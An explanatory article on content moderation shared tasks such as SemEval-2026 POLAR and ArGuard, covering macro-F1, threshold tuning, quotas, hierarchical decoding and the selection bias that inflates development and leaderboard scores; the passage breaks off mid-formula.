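# Content moderation shared tasks: leaderboards and tuning to the public score

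## What is a content moderation shared task, and what does its leaderboard reward?

A shared task is a public competition in which research teams solve the same problem on the same data. The organisers publish the data, and each team builds a system and uploads its answers. A scoring script then compares the submitted labels with the true ones and returns a score, and the leaderboard ranks the teams by that score. *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) traces the practice in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, to American speech-processing campaigns that began in 1987. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counts 67 shared tasks at three major conferences in 2020.

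In a content moderation shared task, teams build classifiers to recognise harmful material, such as hate speech, toxic comments, or prompts that ask a chatbot for something dangerous. A team can climb the leaderboard by making its classifier better at this, but it can also climb without improving the classifier. The ways of doing this depend on exactly what the organisers count.

### From a post to a label to a score

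A moderation classifier works in two steps. First, a model gives each post a number, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the post looks more like the harmful examples in the training data. A separate rule then turns the number into a label. This rule is usually a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, every post that scores above 0.5 gets the label "hateful", and every other post gets "not hateful". The team can set the threshold to any value after training the model.

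Organisers split their data into three parts. Models learn from the training set, which contains posts with their true labels. Teams use the development set to compare versions of a system and decide which to keep. Organisers base the official ranking on the test set, and withhold its labels until the competition ends. They need a separate test set because a model can memorise its training posts, and a team that picks the best of thirty versions on the development set has also fitted its system to those posts, though to a lesser degree. Testing on posts used in neither step gives a fairer estimate of how the system will do on new ones.

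As for the score itself, suppose a set of 100 posts, 20 of them hateful, and a system with these results:

| | System says hateful | System says not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 12 | 8 |
| Truly not hateful | 4 | 76 |

This table is a confusion matrix. The system flagged 16 posts and was right about 12 of them, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, is 12/16 = 0.75. There were 20 hateful posts to find and it found 12, so its recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

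F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.667

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that flagged all 100 posts would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but the F1 is 0.333.

The F1 score for the harmless class is calculated the same way. Of the 84 posts that the system let through, 76 were harmless (precision 0.905), and it let through 76 of the 80 harmless posts (recall 0.95), which gives an F1 of 0.927. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, here (0.667 + 0.927) / 2 = 0.797. Organisers of moderation tasks like it because harmful posts are often the smaller class. A system that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 80% on these 100 posts, but its F1 on the hateful class would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.444.

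Averaging over classes also changes how much each mistake affects the score. If the system above had caught one more of the hateful posts it missed, macro-F1 would rise by about 0.021. Removing one of its four false alarms would raise macro-F1 by about 0.013. Either change would raise accuracy by one point. So a team that wants a higher macro-F1 has reason to care about which errors it makes as well as how many. The class sizes and the formula determine the relative weight of these errors, without any input from moderators on how the harm of a missed threat compares with that of a wrongly deleted joke.

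### POLAR from start to finish

SemEval is an annual workshop that hosts about a dozen shared tasks on the meaning of text. Its Task 9 in 2026, known as POLAR, asked teams to detect online polarisation, which *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) defines as sharp division and antagonism between social, political or identity groups. Polarisation is related to hate speech but distinct from it. The organisers name content moderation as one use for detecting it, and for Burmese, Polish and Chinese they drew on older collections of toxic or hateful posts, which they relabelled. The data covers 22 languages and about 110,000 texts. Subtask 1 asked whether a text was polarised, Subtask 2 asked for the type of polarisation, such as political or religious, and Subtask 3 asked for the rhetorical form, such as stereotyping or dehumanisation. The organisers scored all three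 by macro-F1.

The English data contained 3,222 training texts, 160 development texts and 1,452 test texts. The development set is about a ninth the size of the test set, and small enough for a person to read in one sitting.

According to POLAR's *Important Dates and Task Phases* (2026), teams received the training data on 10 September 2025 and had until 10 January 2026 to develop their systems. In that period, each participant could upload predictions for the development set up to 999 times to Codabench, a website that hosts competitions, and receive a score each time. That allows more than six attempts for each text in the English set. The test phase followed and ran until 1 February. The organisers closed the leaderboard, allowed each participant five submissions and counted only the last, so a team could not submit five versions and keep the best score.

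Naseem and colleagues described these rules after the event. POLAR's *How to Participate*, the page teams had at the time, allows three test submissions instead of five and describes the development leaderboard as disabled, with each team seeing only its own results. Whether the leaderboard was disabled affects whether teams could see their rivals' scores. It matters less for tuning, because in both accounts a team learned its own development score after each upload and only the final test submission counted.

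Teams used the allowance but came nowhere near the limit. Subtask 1 drew 533 participants, who made 5,764 submissions in the development phase and 267 in the test phase. They averaged about eleven development submissions each, and made more than twenty for every test submission. There may well have been a few very heavy users and many people who tried the site once. The count also covers all 22 languages, so it doesn't show how often anyone tried the 160 English texts.

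A team from the University of Tokyo came first in the English ranking for Subtask 1, with a macro-F1 of 0.825. The next two teams scored 0.819 and 0.818, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.773.

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine learning competitions, works differently, as *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes. The organisers shuffle a public and a private set of test items together and release them all without labels. A team submits predictions for every item and should be unable to tell which set an item belongs to. The server scores each submission on both sets but shows the team only the public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. The sizes of the sets vary widely. A speech recognition contest had 3,171 public items and 155,365 private ones, while a contest on voting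 outcomes split its half a million items evenly.

POLAR's development set supplies the running score, like Kaggle's public split, and its test set decides the final ranking, like Kaggle's private split. On Kaggle, every submission includes predictions for both splits. The items are divided between them at random, so the public score should be a fair estimate of the private one. In POLAR, the two sets belong to separate phases.

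*ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition from 2026, which covers harmful content in Arabic and has four subtasks. In A1, systems decide whether a meme is hateful, and in A2 they assign it any of ten finer labels, such as mocking, slurs or sarcasm. In B1, they decide whether a prompt to a language model is safe, and in B2 they sort prompts into seven categories of harm. The meme track has 3,500 memes for training, 500 for development, 500 for "dev-test" and 500 for the final test. Teams first submitted predictions for the dev-test memes, and the organisers then released those labels, so each team could train its final system on 4,500 labelled memes. The organisers rank systems by macro-F1 in all four subtasks. In A2, they average over the ten labels, and one of them, exclusion, applies to just three memes in the test set, so a tenth of the score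 depends on whether a system finds those three and how many other memes it wrongly gives that label.

### What a ranking does to the people in it

A moderation system's score is a rough estimate of something people care about, but its rank is public and easy to quote. POLAR (2026) opens its official results page with a tally of each team's first, second and third places across the languages, where the Tokyo team's eight first places stand out. The margins between places can be tiny. In Hausa, the top three systems in Subtask 1 scored 0.834, 0.832 and 0.831.

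In their 2017 paper, Parra Escartín and colleagues argue that shared tasks are competitive because they publish a ranking, which brings the top teams public acknowledgement. Researchers cite good placements as proof of excellence when they apply for funding, and a bad placement can look worse than none, which gives a team a motive to withdraw. Parra Escartín and colleagues also worry about "gaming the system". If a scoring formula decides who wins, teams will fit their systems to it, and the winning system may not be the best one to use in practice.

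Because this was an argument about motives, some of the same researchers, Parra Escartín and colleagues, ran an anonymous online survey from April to June 2017. They analysed the answers of 167 people who knew what a shared task was. Two thirds said that they tended to tune their systems to the evaluation metric and not to real-world use, and 40% chose "always". Several of those explained in the comments that people enter a competition to do well in it, and that the real-world use is hard to identify for some tasks. The survey also found that 70% leaned towards reporting positive results over negative ones, and 81% agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage.

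These figures are fair evidence that tuning to the metric was normal and that people felt little need to hide it, but they are a poor basis for anything more exact. The respondents selected themselves through mailing lists and social media, many came from machine translation, and the scale had labels only at its two ends, so respondents had to guess what the middle boxes meant. The survey gives only weak support to the 2017 argument about funding, because opinions on whether success in shared tasks matters for future grants varied widely, with equal numbers at both extremes. Of the respondents, 85% strongly agreed that a task should state its metric from the announcement on, although a few noted that this invites overfitting. Honest participants need to know the metric to build towards it, but publishing it also lets teams tune to it.

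In *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) reply to the first of these papers. They accept that teams may tune to a dataset and a metric at the expense of a sound method, and add that secrecy makes this worse, since teams have little wish to write up the ad hoc tricks that won. But they see competition as a way to draw people in and research as the goal, and they think fairness among competitors should come second where the two conflict. They also examined about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016, scaling each team's rank from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Teams with no company members averaged 0.52, and teams made up only of company staff averaged 0.23. This gives some support to the complaint about resources, though company teams may also simply contain more experienced people.

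They also found that roughly 9% of teams never published a description of their system. POLAR ranks only teams that write such a paper. Naseem and colleagues report that 79 teams took part in Subtask 1, but its results list only 56. Some of the other 23 may have run out of time or lost interest. Others may have seen their score and decided not to write a workshop paper about it, in which case the published results slightly overstate how well the field did.

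All this matters more because a team can move a decision threshold in seconds, whereas training a better model takes days of computing, new ideas and some luck. In the worked example above, if a slightly lower threshold caught three more hateful posts and raised three more false alarms, macro-F1 would rise from 0.797 to 0.819 with the same model and the same accuracy. With 999 free submissions, a team can check each such change against the development score immediately. The organisers report that most POLAR systems used thresholds tuned for single labels or languages.

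### The case against leaderboards, and the case for competitions

The best-known recent criticism of a leaderboard concerns chatbots, not moderation. On the website Chatbot Arena, users give the same prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model there in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

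The objection is statistical. Each measured rating is the model's true strength plus some noise from the finite number of votes. Write β̂₁, …, β̂_N for the measured ratings of N variants. If a company publishes the highest, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] for each variant k,

as long as N is at least 2, the variants are draws from the same distribution and their ratings vary at all. The best of several measurements is on average too high, even when the variants are equally good. This upward bias in the score of whichever variant came out on top is a selection effect. To show it in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other companies' or laboratories' models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of them serious candidates for release, got 1097 and 1059, with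 nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disagreed in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, that any company may test variants in private, and that new votes after release remove the bias. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The overlap does not answer the main charge, because two copies of one model differ only by noise, and choosing the one that happened to score higher creates the bias. But LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The large gains in the critique come from a simulation whose spread the critics chose themselves, and they report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. As a concession, LMArena promised that if a company has tested more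 than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release.

Both parties had an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

A separate test set helps protect a shared task from rewarding variants chosen for their lucky scores, a protection Chatbot Arena lacked at the time. LMArena counted votes from the start of private testing towards the published rating, so lucky votes still raised the chosen variant's rating. In POLAR, a team could pick the luckiest of fifty variants on the development set, but the organisers then discarded that score and ranked the team on 1,452 English texts that it had not used to choose the variant.

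Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) use arguments of this kind in the strongest defence of competitions, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They hold that the worst danger in testing modern AI is leakage, meaning any route through which a system gets information about the test that it should not have. A fixed benchmark is exposed to leakage from the day it is published, since later models may be trained on it. A competition gives hundreds or thousands of teams a new problem at the same time, and the platform keeps the answers hidden. With so many people examining the data, somebody usually notices if something leaks. As evidence that competitions produce real progress, they cite one on the stability of mRNA vaccines, in which teams improved predictions by 25% in four weeks. The organisers then confirmed that the solutions also worked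 on much longer molecules than any in the data. They also mention, with some surprise, that Roelofs and colleagues found public rankings on Kaggle to be a good guide to private ones.

Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, which sells the remedy they recommend, but they acknowledge its weakness. In their experience, teams will exploit, "knowingly or unknowingly", anything that helps them on the leaderboard. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of class and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so competitors could infer a file's class from its timestamp.

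Not every shared task has the protections they describe. In the strictest Kaggle contests, a team submits its program, and the platform runs it on hidden data without a network connection. POLAR asked for predictions instead, so teams had the test texts on their own machines. According to the schedule in ACL's *ArGuard 2026 Shared Task at ArabicNLP 2026* (2026), ArGuard teams received the test set on 1 August and had until 6 August to submit. During those five days, a team could run its finished model on the test items, look at the distribution of scores, and decide how many items to label harmful without seeing any true labels.

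## How can changing only the label assignment raise the score?

After training its model, a team still has to decide which scores count as harmful. Any rule that does this without changing the scores is a form of post-hoc label assignment. The simplest is one threshold for every post. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a typical search, from a shared task on distinguishing hate speech from reclaimed language. The team held back a fifth of its labelled data, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on it, and kept the one with the highest F1. In *PSK at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a POLAR team chose a threshold for each language from nine candidates between 0.3 and 0.7, and used the same development score to choose between two models and two ways of averaging them.

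### Ten posts, one model, five thresholds

Suppose that a model has scored ten posts, four of them harmful:

| Post | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Harmful? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The team now tries five thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful posts caught | False alarms | F1, harmful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
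|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.769 | 0.670 |
| 0.40 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.697 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.697 |

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 raises macro-F1 from 0.670 to 0.800. At every threshold, the model ranks the posts in the same order and gives the harmful post the higher score in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless post. So the model is no better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

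With the tuned threshold, the system catches two more harmful posts and raises one more false alarm, which a moderator may well want. But if one team tuned its threshold and a rival with the same model left it at 0.50, their leaderboard scores would differ by 0.13.

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a model ranks all posts by their true probability of being harmful, some threshold on its scores reaches the best F-measure (the family of scores that includes F1) that any classifier could reach. The scores need not be probabilities, as long as the order is right. A model that ranks posts well can therefore still get a low F-measure if its threshold is bad. Changing the threshold doesn't change the ranking, so it can't put post B below post F.

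### Why 0.5 is rarely the best threshold for F1

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. Calibrated means that, for example, 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Flagging these posts would add more errors than it removes, because most of them are harmless.

F1 follows different arithmetic. In counts, it is

F1 = 2 × harmful posts caught / (posts flagged + posts truly harmful)

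Suppose the team flags one more post, whose probability of being harmful is s. The numerator of F1 grows by 2s on average, and the denominator grows by exactly 1. F1 rises if 2s is larger than the current F1, so the post is worth flagging whenever s is above half the current F1. More generally, *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated probabilities, the optimal threshold is half the best achievable F1.

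Because F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. A model whose best F1 is 0.6 should flag every post it scores above 0.3, and weaker models should use lower thresholds. Lipton and colleagues showed that a model that gives every post the same score, the extreme case, maximises its expected F1 by flagging them all.

The result concerns the F1 of one class. Where organisers average the F1 of the harmful and the harmless class, as in POLAR's Subtask 1 and ArGuard's A1, each extra flag also affects the harmless class. The same reasoning then gives a break-even probability of

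s* = [F₊/A + (2 − F₋)/B] / [2/A + 2/B]

where F₊ and F₋ are the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless class, A is the number of flagged posts plus the number of truly harmful ones, and B is the number of unflagged posts plus the number of truly harmless ones. The system with 100 posts in the first section had F₊ = 0.667, F₋ = 0.927, A = 36 and B = 164, which puts the break-even point at 0.37. If the two classes are equally large and the system does equally well on both, the formula returns 0.5. A team should therefore expect the most from moving its threshold when harmful posts are rare.

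*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) measured the size of this gain in practice as a control for a different question. The paper tested models that take a question and a list of allowed answers and return a score for each answer, to see whether they recognise hate speech better when the definition is split into several smaller questions. Part of any improvement could come from splitting the definition simply making the models answer "hate" more often. The control therefore kept the single question and used a fixed threshold, chosen on 200 labelled texts that were not in the test set.

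Across three models and three datasets, the tuned threshold raised macro-F1 in seven of the nine pairings and lowered it in two. The largest gain was from 0.733 to 0.795, the median gain was just under two points, and the two losses were half a point and one point. For one model, splitting the question raised macro-F1 from 0.821 to 0.845, but changing the threshold alone also gave 0.845. Splitting the question was significantly better than the tuned threshold in one pairing and significantly worse in three.

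Tuning the threshold can also leave the score unchanged. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a study of Turkish posts that stigmatise stuttering, researchers trained the same classifier 20 times from different random starting points and picked a threshold each time. The thresholds varied widely, with a mean of 0.36 and a spread of 0.23, yet the mean test macro-F1 was 85.17%, the same as with a threshold of 0.5. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) suggests a likely reason. It plots F1 against every possible threshold and shows that some hate speech detectors keep about the same F1 over a wide range of thresholds, while others lose most of it outside a narrow range. If a model gives nearly all posts a score close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold between those extremes changes few labels.

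### A threshold for each class

In POLAR's Subtask 2, a text can have any of five labels, and in ArGuard's A2, a meme can have any of ten. A label's threshold affects only that label's F1, so a team can tune each threshold separately and add up the gains. The thresholds should also differ under the half-F1 result, because the model will be better at some labels than at others.

Lipton and colleagues showed where this can lead with a system that assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles. The best F1 for "Humans" was 0.916, at a threshold of 0.458, and the best F1 for "Adult" was 0.700, at a threshold of 0.350. The model had learned practically nothing about "Platypus", so the optimal threshold for that term was about 0.0002, and the system attached "Platypus" and several other very rare terms to more than a third of all test articles. Nobody would use such a classifier in a single-label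 task, but a respectable macro-F1, averaged over thousands of labels, can hide its absurd output.

Moderation labels are often rare too, and in Oguntade (2026), in *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal*, tuning a threshold for each of them made an enormous difference on paper. Oguntade entered POLAR in English and Swahili, and held back a fifth of the training data as a validation set, in effect a private development set. The search for thresholds had two stages:

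1. Try one shared threshold for all labels, from 0.20 to 0.80 in steps of 0.05, and keep the value with the highest validation macro-F1.
2. Take one label at a time and try every threshold within 0.15 of that value, in steps of 0.01 and never outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, while the other labels' thresholds stay as they are.

With five labels, that makes at most 13 + 5 × 31 = 168 settings. The model has to score the validation texts only once, so the whole search takes very little computing. These were the validation results for Subtask 2:

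| Language | Model | Macro-F1 before tuning | Macro-F1 after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DistilBERT-multilingual | 0.245 | 0.464 |
| English | AfriBERTa-large | 0.330 | 0.437 |
| Swahili | AfriBERTa-large | 0.132 | 0.556 |
| Swahili | SwahBERT | 0.210 | 0.325 |

The figures are from the paper's results table, but the paper's text differs from the table in several places. SwahBERT's score after tuning is 0.5325 in the text and 0.325 in the table. The text also describes a rise from 0.14 to 0.556 as 26.5 points, though the difference is 41.6. The introduction presents 0.464 and 0.556 as official test scores for a different subtask. The table seems more reliable, but it could also contain an error.

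If the table is right, tuning changed the scores and also reversed the order of the two models in both languages. A researcher who compared the models at a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded the better one each time.

Much of the jump probably came from 0.5 being a poor threshold for these models. To stop them from ignoring rare labels, Oguntade multiplied the training penalty for missing a label by w, the number of texts without the label divided by the number with it. This distorts the scores: if the true probability of a label is s, a perfectly fitted model returns ws / (ws + 1 − s), which is 0.5 when s equals the label's overall share. Only 2.2% of the English texts had the label for gender or sexual polarisation, so at a threshold of 0.5, such a model would assign it to any text with a true probability above 2.2%. With calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the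 maximum F1. Oguntade reports an F1 of 0.28 for this label, which puts the best threshold at a true probability of about 0.14, or a distorted score of about 0.88. Real models don't fit this perfectly, but the calculation shows how a threshold far above 0.5 can be right when scores aren't calibrated, and it suggests that much of the tuning corrected a distortion introduced by the training penalty.

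On the official test set, the system scored 0.341 in English and 0.498 in Swahili, 12 and 6 points below the tuned validation scores. Oguntade attributes the drop to overfitted thresholds in one passage and to a shift in the data in another. The paper doesn't report test scores for the same models at a threshold of 0.5, so we can't tell how much of the gain from tuning carried over to the test set. Some of it probably did, because both test scores are well above the untuned validation scores.

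Another POLAR entrant, Anampiu (2026), in *Aaron at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, worked on the same two languages, weighted rare labels by the same formula and also tuned a threshold per label, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. The paper reports a gain of only 0.87 to 5.98 points over a threshold of 0.5, and even the upper figure is doubtful because the paper also gives 5.98 points as the gain from weighting the labels. In English, the two tuned systems scored almost the same on their validation sets, 0.464 for Oguntade and 0.472 for Anampiu. On the test set, Anampiu scored 0.462 and Oguntade 0.341, barely above the organisers' baseline of 0.333. In Swahili, Oguntade scored higher, with 0.498 to Anampiu's 0.481. A high score after threshold tuning is evidently not enough by itself to predict how a system will do on the test set.

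Outside moderation, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) found the same mixed results when labeling sentences with the human values they express. Tuning the thresholds raised macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 for one pair of labels and from 0.48 to 0.51 for another. For a third, very unbalanced pair, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.417 to 0.38 because the search had produced extreme thresholds.

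### Quotas and top-k assignment

A team can choose how many posts to label instead of choosing a threshold. It sorts the test posts by score and labels the top k, where k might be the share of harmful posts in the training data multiplied by the size of the test set. In the ten-post example, a team using a 40% quota flags posts A to D and gets a macro-F1 of 0.792 without searching for a good threshold.

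Quotas are attractive because they don't depend on calibration. If a retrained model's scores are all somewhat higher, a fixed threshold flags too many posts, but a quota flags as many as before. A quota also limits the damage a rare label can do, which might matter in ArGuard's A2. Only 10 of the training memes have its rarest label, exclusion, so a quota based on the training share would allow one test meme to have it. If that meme were one of the three true cases, F1 for exclusion would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5, and macro-F1 would rise by a tenth of that, 0.05. This is more than the winner's lead of 0.029 over the runner-up in the A2 results that Alam and colleagues report. If the guess were wrong, the label would add nothing to macro-F1.

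"Top-k" can also refer to a different rule, in which each post gets its own k highest-scoring labels. If k is 2, a meme with scores of 0.4 for sarcasm, 0.3 for humour and 0.1 for mocking would get the first two labels, regardless of the other memes' scores. DetectorAI, which placed fourth in A2 with a macro-F1 of 0.360, used what Alam and colleagues list as "top-k, label-frequency-aware calibration", which could describe either rule. The two rules differ greatly in whether a system using them could work outside the competition.

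Lipton and colleagues' procedure sets a quota of flags that maximises expected F1 on a given batch of posts. It uses the model's probabilities to calculate the expected F1 for every possible number of flags, then keeps the number with the highest value. This requires the model's scores for the whole batch but no true labels.

### Decoding that respects a label hierarchy

Some labels imply others. A meme can't be a hateful insult without being hateful. A model that scores each label separately may still assign contradictory labels, and a team can remove the contradictions after training.

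The simplest version is a gate, such as the one *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes for a shared task on sexism in memes. If the model's probability that a meme is sexist is below 0.5, the meme gets none of the finer labels. Otherwise it gets every category of sexism that scores at least 0.5. If no category does, it gets the highest-scoring one, because the task requires a sexist meme to have at least one category. The team left all the thresholds at 0.5 and tuned nothing.

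In ArGuard, the hierarchy comes from the annotation scheme of the meme collection presented in *AHA-Memes* (2026). Seven labels, including mocking, slurs and exclusion, describe kinds of hateful attack. Humour and sarcasm apply to memes that are not hateful, and "other" can apply to both hateful and non-hateful memes. In *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Khelili and Abdeli (2026) confirmed that no meme labelled as humour or sarcasm in the training data was also hateful.

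Their system also outputs an estimate of the probability that a meme is hateful. The cascade rule multiplies the scores of the seven attack labels by this probability, and the scores of humour and sarcasm by the probability that the meme is not hateful. The score for "other" does not change. If a meme scores 0.6 for mocking and 0.5 for humour, and the probability that it is hateful is 0.2, mocking falls to 0.12 and humour to 0.40. Unlike a gate, the rule can keep a label with a very high score even when there is some doubt about whether the meme is hateful.

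After this step, Khelili and Abdeli tuned a threshold for each class on the 500 development memes, using a grid of 19 values. The best threshold was 0.10 for sarcasm and 0.55 for "other". They attribute the low threshold to sarcasm being rare, but it is the most common label in the training data, with 934 memes. The threshold may instead be low because the cascade had already multiplied the sarcasm scores by a number below 1, but left the scores for "other" unchanged.

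The two steps together raised macro-F1 from 0.3276 to 0.3450 on the development set and from 0.2969 to 0.3092 on the test set. The two gains come from different training runs because the team didn't save its models between the phases. The official submission came from yet another run and scored 0.3142. Each gain is still a fair comparison, because it compares two ways of labelling within one run. The test gain of 1.2 points is modest but credible, since it is more than twice the half-point difference between the rerun and the official submission. It moved the test score from roughly the organisers' baseline of 0.295 to clearly above it. Khelili and Abdeli didn't test the cascade without the tuned thresholds, so it is unknown how much each step contributed.

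The official submission still did badly on the rare labels. Its F1 on exclusion was 0.046. The test set had three true cases, so the system must have given the label to at least 40 memes. Lipton and colleagues' platypus example shows the same over-assignment on a larger scale. Here, the threshold was based on the four exclusion memes in the development set.

The same team found that the results of such a search can be unstable. For A1, the plain hateful-or-not subtask, Khelili and Abdeli tried 37 thresholds on each of three variants of their system and kept the combination that scored best on the development set. When they repeated the training with identical settings and the same random seed, different variants scored best, though all were within half a point of each other. The resulting systems performed about equally well on the test set, at 0.756 and 0.760. But a claim that one variant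 was the better design would have depended on which run the team looked at.

The system that won A2, by Ahmed Younis, combined both methods. It averaged the probabilities of eight fine-tuned copies of a model that reads image and text together, then applied a separate threshold for each class and a decoding step that respected the hierarchy. Alam and colleagues present the last two steps as a response to prior shift, since the test set had fewer hateful memes than the training set. Younis evidently considered these steps important, since the title of the system's paper begins "Calibration is most of what you tune". The official results are less clear about how much they helped. The system led on both macro-F1, with 0.419, and micro-F1, with 0.576 against 0.536 for the runner-up. Micro-F1 pools all labels, so it depends mostly on the common ones. Thresholds that favour macro-F1 tend to over-assign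 rare labels, which lowers micro-F1, so a lead on both measures suggests that the underlying model was also stronger.

### When is such a rule legitimate?

One way to separate acceptable rules from dubious ones is to consider how they would work after the competition. A rule is acceptable if the team could have fixed it in advance and applied it to a single new post, and dubious if it requires the whole test set.

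A single threshold and per-class thresholds both pass, no matter how many settings the team tried to find them. Oguntade's five numbers would work on any new text. The cascade and the gate also pass, because the hierarchy is part of the label definitions. So does a top-k rule that picks the best k labels for each post. A quota over the test set fails. In the ten-post example, post D is flagged with a score of 0.44 because only three posts scored higher. The same post would not be flagged among ten higher-scoring posts.

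The procedure that Lipton and colleagues use to maximise expected F1 on a batch fails for the same reason, which they call the batch observation. In their example, an item has a 0.1 probability of being positive. The optimal rule flags it if it is the most suspicious item in its batch. If all the other items in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best expected F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3 and the rule does not flag the item.

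Whether some methods are legitimate depends on the data they are given. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) proposes an algorithm that uses unlabelled examples to help estimate the best threshold. A platform could legitimately run it on last month's posts and fix the threshold before the next post arrives. If a competitor ran the same code on the unlabelled test set, the threshold would be fitted to the 500 or 1,500 texts that decide the ranking, and nobody would know how well it worked on other texts until someone tested it.

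A fair objection to the test is that moderators do work with quotas. If a team can read 500 posts a day, it is sensible to send them the 500 highest-scoring ones, even though a post's treatment then depends on what else people wrote that day. But that quota comes from the reviewers' capacity, and the output is a list of posts to review. A label in a shared task is supposed to state whether a post is hateful, and the quota there comes from a guess about how many hateful posts the organisers put in the test set. Organisers who want to reward good review lists can score the ranking directly, without asking for labels.

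Thresholds chosen on 14 examples of a rare label, about the number Oguntade's English validation set had for gender and sexual polarisation, pass the test and are legitimate, but they may still be badly wrong. A rule that fails the test isn't necessarily cheating, since organisers who release the whole test set at once, as POLAR and ArGuard did, make batch rules possible and may not object to them. But the gain from a batch rule depends on that particular set of posts, so a platform that adopted the winning system could not expect to get it.

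## Why do development scores overstate test scores?

If organisers split a pool of labelled posts at random into a development set and a test set, a system that a team fixed in advance should do about equally well on both. Its two scores will still differ because of sampling noise, the luck of which posts end up in which set. This noise can push the development score up or down. But teams usually try several systems and keep the one with the best development score. This adds the selection effect, which on average pushes that score up.

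### How far luck moves a score

For accuracy, the usual measure of sampling noise is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the system's true accuracy and n is the number of posts. About two thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the truth, and about 95% within two. For a system with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 3.2 points on the 160 English development texts in POLAR and 1.05 points on the 1,452 test texts. The same system could easily score 77% or 83% in development, and about one time in twenty it would land below 74% or above 86%.

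The formula understates the noise in scores for most moderation tasks. It assumes that posts are independent, but posts by the same author or from the same channel tend to be similar, so a system often gets several of them right or wrong together. The formula is also for accuracy, and macro-F1 is usually noisier when one class is rare, because half of the score (or a tenth, with ten labels instead of two) then depends on a handful of posts.

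### What picking the winner adds

Now suppose that a team has 13 variants of a system, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and that their luck on the development set is independent. The variant with the highest score is simply the luckiest. If κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the winner looks better than it is by

bias = κ × SE

For 13 variants, κ is 1.67, so on 160 texts the winner would appear to have an accuracy of about 85%. On the test set, its luck is drawn afresh and averages zero, so its expected score falls back to 80%. The normal approximation gives these biases for other numbers of variants:

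| Equally good, independent variants | Bias on 160 texts | Bias on 1,452 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 13 | 5.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 999 | 10.2 points | 3.4 points |

Most of the bias comes from the first variants tried. Choosing among just four inflates the score by 3.3 points on the small set of 160 texts, and going from 50 to 999, the most that POLAR allowed, adds about the same amount. Using a larger development set reduces the bias far more than trying fewer variants does. Choosing among 999 variants on 1,452 texts produces about the same bias as choosing among four on 160.

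Real variants aren't equally good, and this reduces the bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for language models that improve in rounds, where each round tests several changes and keeps the best. On fresh data, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

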